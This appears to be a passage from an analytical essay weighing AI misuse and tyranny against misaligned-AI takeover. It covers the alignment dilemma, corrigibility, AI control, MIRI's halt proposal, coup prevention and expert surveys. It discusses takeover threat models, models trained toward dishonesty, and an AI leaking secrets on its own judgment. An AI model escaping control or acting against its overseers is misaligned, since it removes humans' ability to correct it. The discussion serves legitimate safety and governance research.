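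Someone who wants to rule needs subjects, but not necessarily many. One ruler might want to govern all eight billion people, while another might be content with several hundred courtiers, too few to be confident that the species would continue. Killing people the ruler had no use for would take effort and might bring no benefit, so the ruler could easily leave them alone. But they would be spared only because the ruler had no motive to kill them, and that could change if the ruler wanted their land for something else.

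Profit is the least reliable motive for keeping people alive, even though it protects the most people today. Owners whose machines could make everything they wanted might trade only with one another, for land or minerals, which would require only a few rich survivors. If they kept seeking money because they enjoyed being richer than everyone else, they would need other people to compare themselves with, but their motive for keeping those people alive would then be status rather than profit.

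Once AI does the work, selfish motives give no dependable protection to billions of people and only uncertain protection to the species. Most people would still not kill everyone, but mainly because of affection, loyalty and a reluctance to kill. Humanity would have much better prospects under a ruler with these feelings than under an AI without them. But the self-interest argument would then depend on human decency, which is harder to rely on in someone who has just seized control of the world.

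The timing of automation also matters. A dictator who took power while people still did most of the physical work would have to keep a large population alive, perhaps for decades. By the time robots could replace people, the dictator might be used to having them around and see no point in mass murder. If companies had already automated nearly everything, as in gradual disempowerment, a new dictator would never have needed the population.

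A dictator's monopoly would limit the number of people who could cause extinction. With one person in control, n is 1 and the risk of deliberate extinction is that person's q. Suppose the struggle for power favours ruthless people, so that the winner's q is 2 percent instead of the 1 in 1,000 used in the earlier example. The risk would then be about the same as from 20 ordinary actors, and far below the near-certainty that comes with 10,000 of them. But the monopoly would also leave no one strong enough to overthrow the dictator, so it is the arrangement most likely to make a tyranny permanent.

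## How the argument shapes priorities in AI safety

Many measures against one AI danger make another worse, so people who work on AI safety often face trade-offs such as the choice between many owners of obedient AI and a single dictator. Those who accept the self-interest argument will usually tolerate some extra misuse to reduce misalignment, while those who fear permanent tyranny as much as extinction will tolerate much less.

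### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an "AGI alignment dilemma". If developers build a misaligned AGI, it may take control of the world, and if they build an aligned one, its operators may do so. The second half of the dilemma draws on the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Friederich wants liberal democracies to aim for symbiosis with AGI rather than alignment, so that it serves society without obeying any particular person.

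Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that an AGI could in principle serve everyone with a moral claim. In practice, developers steer models with general-purpose techniques that other people can use to give a model much narrower goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, whoever picks the human raters can change what a model learns. In constitutional AI, another model does the rating. The Anthropic researchers who invented the method acknowledged that this makes it easier to train "pernicious systems" as well as good ones.

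A third technique, representation engineering, changes the patterns of activity inside a model. Researchers can find the pattern that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen it while the model runs, or insert a pattern that makes the model more dishonest. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has unless someone publishes or steals the weights.

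Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, because developers could then fix a mistake in its goals. But a thief or dictator who gained control of a corrigible AI could also change its goals.

The self-interest argument would settle the dilemma in favour of alignment if misuse were much less deadly than an AI takeover. In an earlier illustration, a takeover had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and misuse had a 2 percent chance. With those figures, alignment research reduces the risk of extinction unless it adds more than 25 percentage points to the chance of misuse for every point it takes off the chance of a takeover. Few people expect it to increase the chance of misuse that much.

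The limit is much tighter if permanent tyranny counts as well. If misuse has a 42 percent chance of ending in extinction or tyranny, and every AI takeover counts as existential, the limit is about 2.4 points. It falls to one point if the research mainly helps people who would certainly impose a permanent tyranny. Alignment research could still be worthwhile, but researchers would need to look closely at who else it helps.

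### Safety work that gives operators less power

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases the risk of misuse, depending on how large that increase is compared with the reduction in misalignment risk. But they would like more work on methods that avoid the trade-off.

One candidate is robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A robust model is harder to trick into helping a criminal, and robustness research does not directly give operators new ways to choose the model's goals. However, a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect.

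Another is AI control, a set of methods for preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. For instance, developers might build systems that follow learned habits instead of making long-term plans, or give systems goals with a natural stopping point.

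They also want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how the method could help malicious people, and they want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. Testing for misuse by designers is a sensible response to the dilemma, because designers are the people best placed to use an obedient AI to seize power.

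Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more confidence in governance, because many political measures seem to reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. If companies and countries raced less, they would have more time to find dangerous goals in AI systems and to prevent misuse. Outside risk assessments, legal liability for harm and customer identity checks might also reduce both risks. Social measures probably have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on people's motives, their access to AI and how closely others watch them. Laws will not restrain an AI powerful enough to disempower humanity once it has escaped human control.

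### Whether easier alignment does more harm than good

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, warns that easier alignment could also help people who want to misuse AI. Language agents store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to act on them. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had proposed them as a way to make alignment easier, since people can state a goal in plain words and read the agent's plans. Yum accepts that this might work, but points out that terrorists, criminals and rogue states could state their goals in plain words too. More of them might try to use AI for harm if they merely believed that alignment had become easy.

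Yum is fairly confident that easier alignment helps malicious people, and argues more tentatively that it will do more harm than good overall. Yum supports the second claim partly by listing good results of well-aligned AI (better cancer detection and economic growth) and bad ones (cyberattacks, surveillance and advanced bioweapons).

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that such a list cannot settle the question. Surveillance will improve with computer vision whether or not anyone solves alignment, so alignment research isn't to blame for all of it. The effects of that research should be compared with what would happen if AI advanced at its normal rate without it. The list also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, although preventing one is the main reason to do the research.

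Yum suggests that misaligned systems are often harmless, and mentions a virtual assistant that gave an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended, and that a virtual assistant's unhelpful answer is little evidence about such agents.

Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison, but making it requires estimates of how much alignment research changes the chance of each disaster. The self-interest argument does not provide those estimates. Someone who accepted it could still agree with Yum if easier alignment prevented very few takeovers and gave thousands of terrorists a weapon that could kill everyone.

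### MIRI's four paths

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, rate four possible responses to advanced AI. In the one they prefer, countries build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it, perhaps for decades. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and keep it from everyone else. Under a light-touch policy, companies make most of the decisions. Under a threat of sabotage, countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to wreck them.

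| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher use "misuse" mainly for harm by malicious or careless people, such as terrorists with biological weapons. They put permanent dictatorship under lock-in, so misuse in the wider sense appears in more than one column.

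The ratings do not distinguish recoverable from unrecoverable harms. "War" could mean a conflict that kills a million people or one that ends civilization, and "misuse" could mean anything from an expensive cyberattack to extinction. Someone who cares mainly about existential catastrophe should therefore give more weight to the columns for loss of control and lock-in.

However, no weighting of the columns can put another path above a halt, because a halt does at least as well as every other path in every column. A critic has to dispute the ratings or argue that a halt is not achievable. Barnett and Scher base the ratings on their own analysis and list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt.

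The weight given to each risk affects the choice between a national project and a light-touch policy. Both carry a high risk of losing control of AI. The project does better on misuse, because fewer people would get dangerous AI, but worse on war and lock-in. Someone who accepts the self-interest argument will worry less about terrorists causing extinction, and so have less reason to favour the project. Threatened sabotage looks better than the project on two of these risks and no worse on the others.

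In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the research called a global halt the only sufficient response. It said the risk of a halt leading to tyranny would be relatively low if many countries built the off switch together, and higher if one country imposed the halt on everyone else after winning an overwhelming advantage.

In the Windows on Theory essay, Boaz Barak writes that a pause could also concentrate power in other ways, such as through intrusive inspections. He adds that it might protect today's leading companies from competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested weapons. He still wants research on verification and thinks governments should consider a verified pause.

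### Keeping AI from rivals

Barnett and Scher base the national project on ideas from Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of the strategy. The project would first have to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and hostile states, above all China, and then build more powerful AI at home. Its supporters fear what a rival would do with obedient AI. The self-interest argument does little to address that fear, because China's leaders, who surely want to live, could still deny other people their freedom.

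Barak shares part of this concern. He hopes both countries can prosper, but he thinks a world dominated by China under its present regime would not be free. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to stay ahead. He expects export controls to help only for a limited time and puts more emphasis on building capacity at home. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and the gap is growing.

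Racing to stay ahead leaves less time for safety. Suppose racing makes a rival's victory 10 percentage points less likely, and such a victory would have a 40 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny. Racing then reduces the existential risk from a rival's victory by 4 percentage points. If every AI takeover counts as existential, racing does more harm than good when it raises the chance of a takeover by more than 4 points. The calculation also depends on the winning country not becoming a tyranny itself, which Barnett and Scher consider a serious danger of the national project.

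MIRI has a more basic reason for rejecting the strategy. It expects the AI systems themselves to end up with power even if the United States wins the race.

### Preventing a coup at home

Other researchers, including Tom Davidson, worry about a coup in a democracy. Their work makes sense even if the self-interest argument is right about extinction, because a successful coup could be an existential catastrophe even if nearly everyone survived.

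Barak explains how AI could weaken the usual defences. If a government orders its tax officials to harass political opponents, some of them may resign or tell the press, but AI systems doing the same job might do neither. Most surveillance laws were written before AI could identify anonymous people or make millions of official decisions. Courts and legislatures have also been slower than the executive to adopt AI. Anyone with exclusive access to the best models would have a further advantage.

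One possible defence is to train AI to refuse. Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, includes a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but expects the method to fail. A model in a classified facility cannot read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not know that its task is part of a coup. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules, and will press companies for versions that refuse less. He also does not want an "AI Snowden" to decide which state secrets to leak.

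He would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens powerful AI of their own. An AI could inspect secret files that no outside person may see, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Officials also could not hide wrongdoing from it among large numbers of documents. The plan's weakness is that somebody has to choose the monitor's instructions and act on its reports, and the monitor will not stop a coup if the people planning it control both.

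A model's refusals and outside oversight can cover each other's weaknesses. A refusal might delay a plot that no inspector has noticed, and an inspector might know more than the model about the wider situation. But both can block what the operator wants, so neither fits a policy of making AI as obedient as possible.

### Restricting AI or spreading it

Barak describes a tension between controlling AI models and distributing them. To prevent terrorism, governments might keep the best models for themselves and a few trusted companies, but preventing a dictatorship might mean giving as many people as possible access to them. He thinks neither extreme is likely to end well and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

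The right balance depends on the type of attack. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because even a small hospital could have software that installs updates and monitors its network all day. He therefore wants defenders to get capable models quickly. He is less sure about biological weapons. A model that refuses to help with them can delay attackers, but open models keep improving, so he wants governments to use the delay to screen orders for DNA, detect outbreaks early and prepare vaccines.

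Barak also argues that monitoring can make wide access safer. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but doing so would be much riskier if the company might detect and expose the plan. The threat of exposure would deter people who have something to lose, but it would do less to stop someone who intends to die in the attack.

Companies cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers. Barnett and Scher add that open release makes a halt harder, because more groups can then work on advanced AI. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that open models have allowed independent researchers to study safety with little money, and that keeping powerful AI in a few hands could itself lead to catastrophic misuse.

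The self-interest argument can support either spreading AI widely or restricting who develops it. If misusers are unlikely to kill everyone, spreading AI looks safer, and it prevents a monopoly. But every additional developer might accidentally build a misaligned AI, which is the greater danger according to the argument. People who expect alignment to be hard will probably favour restrictions, while those who expect it to be easy have more reason to fear a monopoly.

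### Which humans are in control

People who call for keeping AI under human control often don't specify which humans should control it. Company safety policies mainly address other questions. Barak notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover catastrophic misuse, and that discussions of such misuse often focus on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can defend against all of these threats and still use its own AI to gain power.

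Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or government authority. The regulator reportedly makes companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A model that passes these tests is under human control, and the rules make clear that the Chinese government holds that control.

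Ball and Hackemann also give American examples. The Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, and its tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann say the company also adjusted Grok to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

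They consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and don't want to halt it. They call for competition among models, better audits and public education, and they want researchers to think about how others could use their methods. Their examples of censorship and manipulation don't show that anyone is close to a permanent dictatorship. But a government can censor and manipulate people without physically harming them, so its wish to keep its subjects alive gives it no reason to hold back.

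Governments could define "human control" more precisely by stating who may change an AI's goals, who may inspect the changes and who can remove those people from office. Barak thinks the democratic process should determine how governments use AI and who oversees it. That would rule out control by a few company executives, although an elected leader might later try to escape those limits.

### Where people and money go

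Hutchinson uses a version of the self-interest argument in her 2026 essay about longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future. She writes that someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction could focus on misaligned AI rather than misuse. But she has noticed longtermists moving towards work on extreme concentrations of power.

Hutchinson sees some good reasons for the change. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, and more people now work on it. AI has also advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to plan a power grab, but perhaps too quickly for governments to stop one. And she thinks the American government has become less respectful of the separation of powers. But she suspects that people are also following a fashion, or prefer a risk that is easier to explain to the public than extinction.

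She mainly doubts that anything except extinction can be relied on to last. The effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade within years or centuries, while extinction is permanent. A commenter replied that preventing extinction today, too, has a lasting effect only if the risk of extinction later falls to almost nothing. Many people expect settling other planets to reduce the risk that far. If it did, the commenter argued, it might preserve the settlers' ideas and governments as well as their lives.

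William MacAskill, responding to the same essay, thought the focus on extinction was mistaken for another reason. He expected an AI that disempowered humanity to spread through space, so the future would still contain a civilization of some kind. He put the chance at under 1 percent that something would happen by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars. To him, AI safety is about who guides the future. On this view, misuse and misalignment differ much less, since either could put the wrong agent in charge.

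MacAskill also reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, in which respondents said where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned and power-seeking AI came second, and biological risk came fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond might not have been typical.

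Priorities also depend on where one more person would be most useful, not just on which danger is larger. MacAskill guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to extreme concentration of power, after adjusting for quality. If every doubling of effort removes the same share of either risk, and alignment already gets 10 times as much effort, misaligned AI would have to be 10 times as dangerous for one more person to do as much good working on alignment. Someone could therefore think misaligned AI is five times as dangerous and still choose to work on concentration of power.

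An older survey found little agreement about the dangers themselves. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported the views of 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the chance that each of several scenarios was responsible. The median estimates for misuse, war and three kinds of misalignment were each between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent.

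The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50 percent, so misalignment as a whole still ranked highest. But each scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one researcher. The respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates ChatGPT and the first AI agents that could do much useful work.

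Later surveys covered different questions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on more than 270 experts from many countries. It includes the judgement that centralization of power is perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it. That would be difficult to reverse with technical measures alone. However, a persistent risk is not necessarily the largest one.

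In *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical research for importance and for how much progress seemed possible. Some of the areas they rated most promising were better oversight of AI agents and tests of whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The weapons and cyberattack tests are useful mainly against misuse, and the deception tests mainly against misalignment. A laboratory that followed this advice would work on both dangers without deciding which is worse.

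### When the ranking matters little

If both dangers are large, ranking them may not be very useful. Extinction is permanent, so humanity would have to prevent both kinds, whichever was more likely. The ranking also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, misuse is most of the remaining problem, but if it is very hard, preventing misuse will not protect people from a misaligned AI.

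The dangers also make each other worse. A commenter on Hutchinson's essay suggested that a totalitarian ruler might give an AI more and more control to stay in power, which would make it easier for the AI to take over. If so, preventing a dictatorship could also reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Hutchinson mentions two measures that could help with both dangers: a pause in AI development and protection for company employees who report wrongdoing.

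Researchers have to choose what to work on, and governments sometimes have to accept more risk from misuse to reduce the risk from misalignment, or the reverse. Even fairly large disagreements about how many people would die in an AI takeover may not change those choices. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that estimates of these deaths, including his own, should make little difference to what people do, and he and Nate Soares agree that a takeover would ruin the future even if people survived.

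The earlier trade-off somewhat supports that view. Greenblatt's estimate lowers the chance that a takeover kills everyone from 50 to 25 percent. Alignment research would then reduce the risk of extinction as long as it raised the chance of misuse by less than 12.5 percentage points, instead of 25, for every point it took off the chance of a takeover. If permanent loss of control also counts as an existential catastrophe, the limit stays at about 2.4 points however many people the AI spares.
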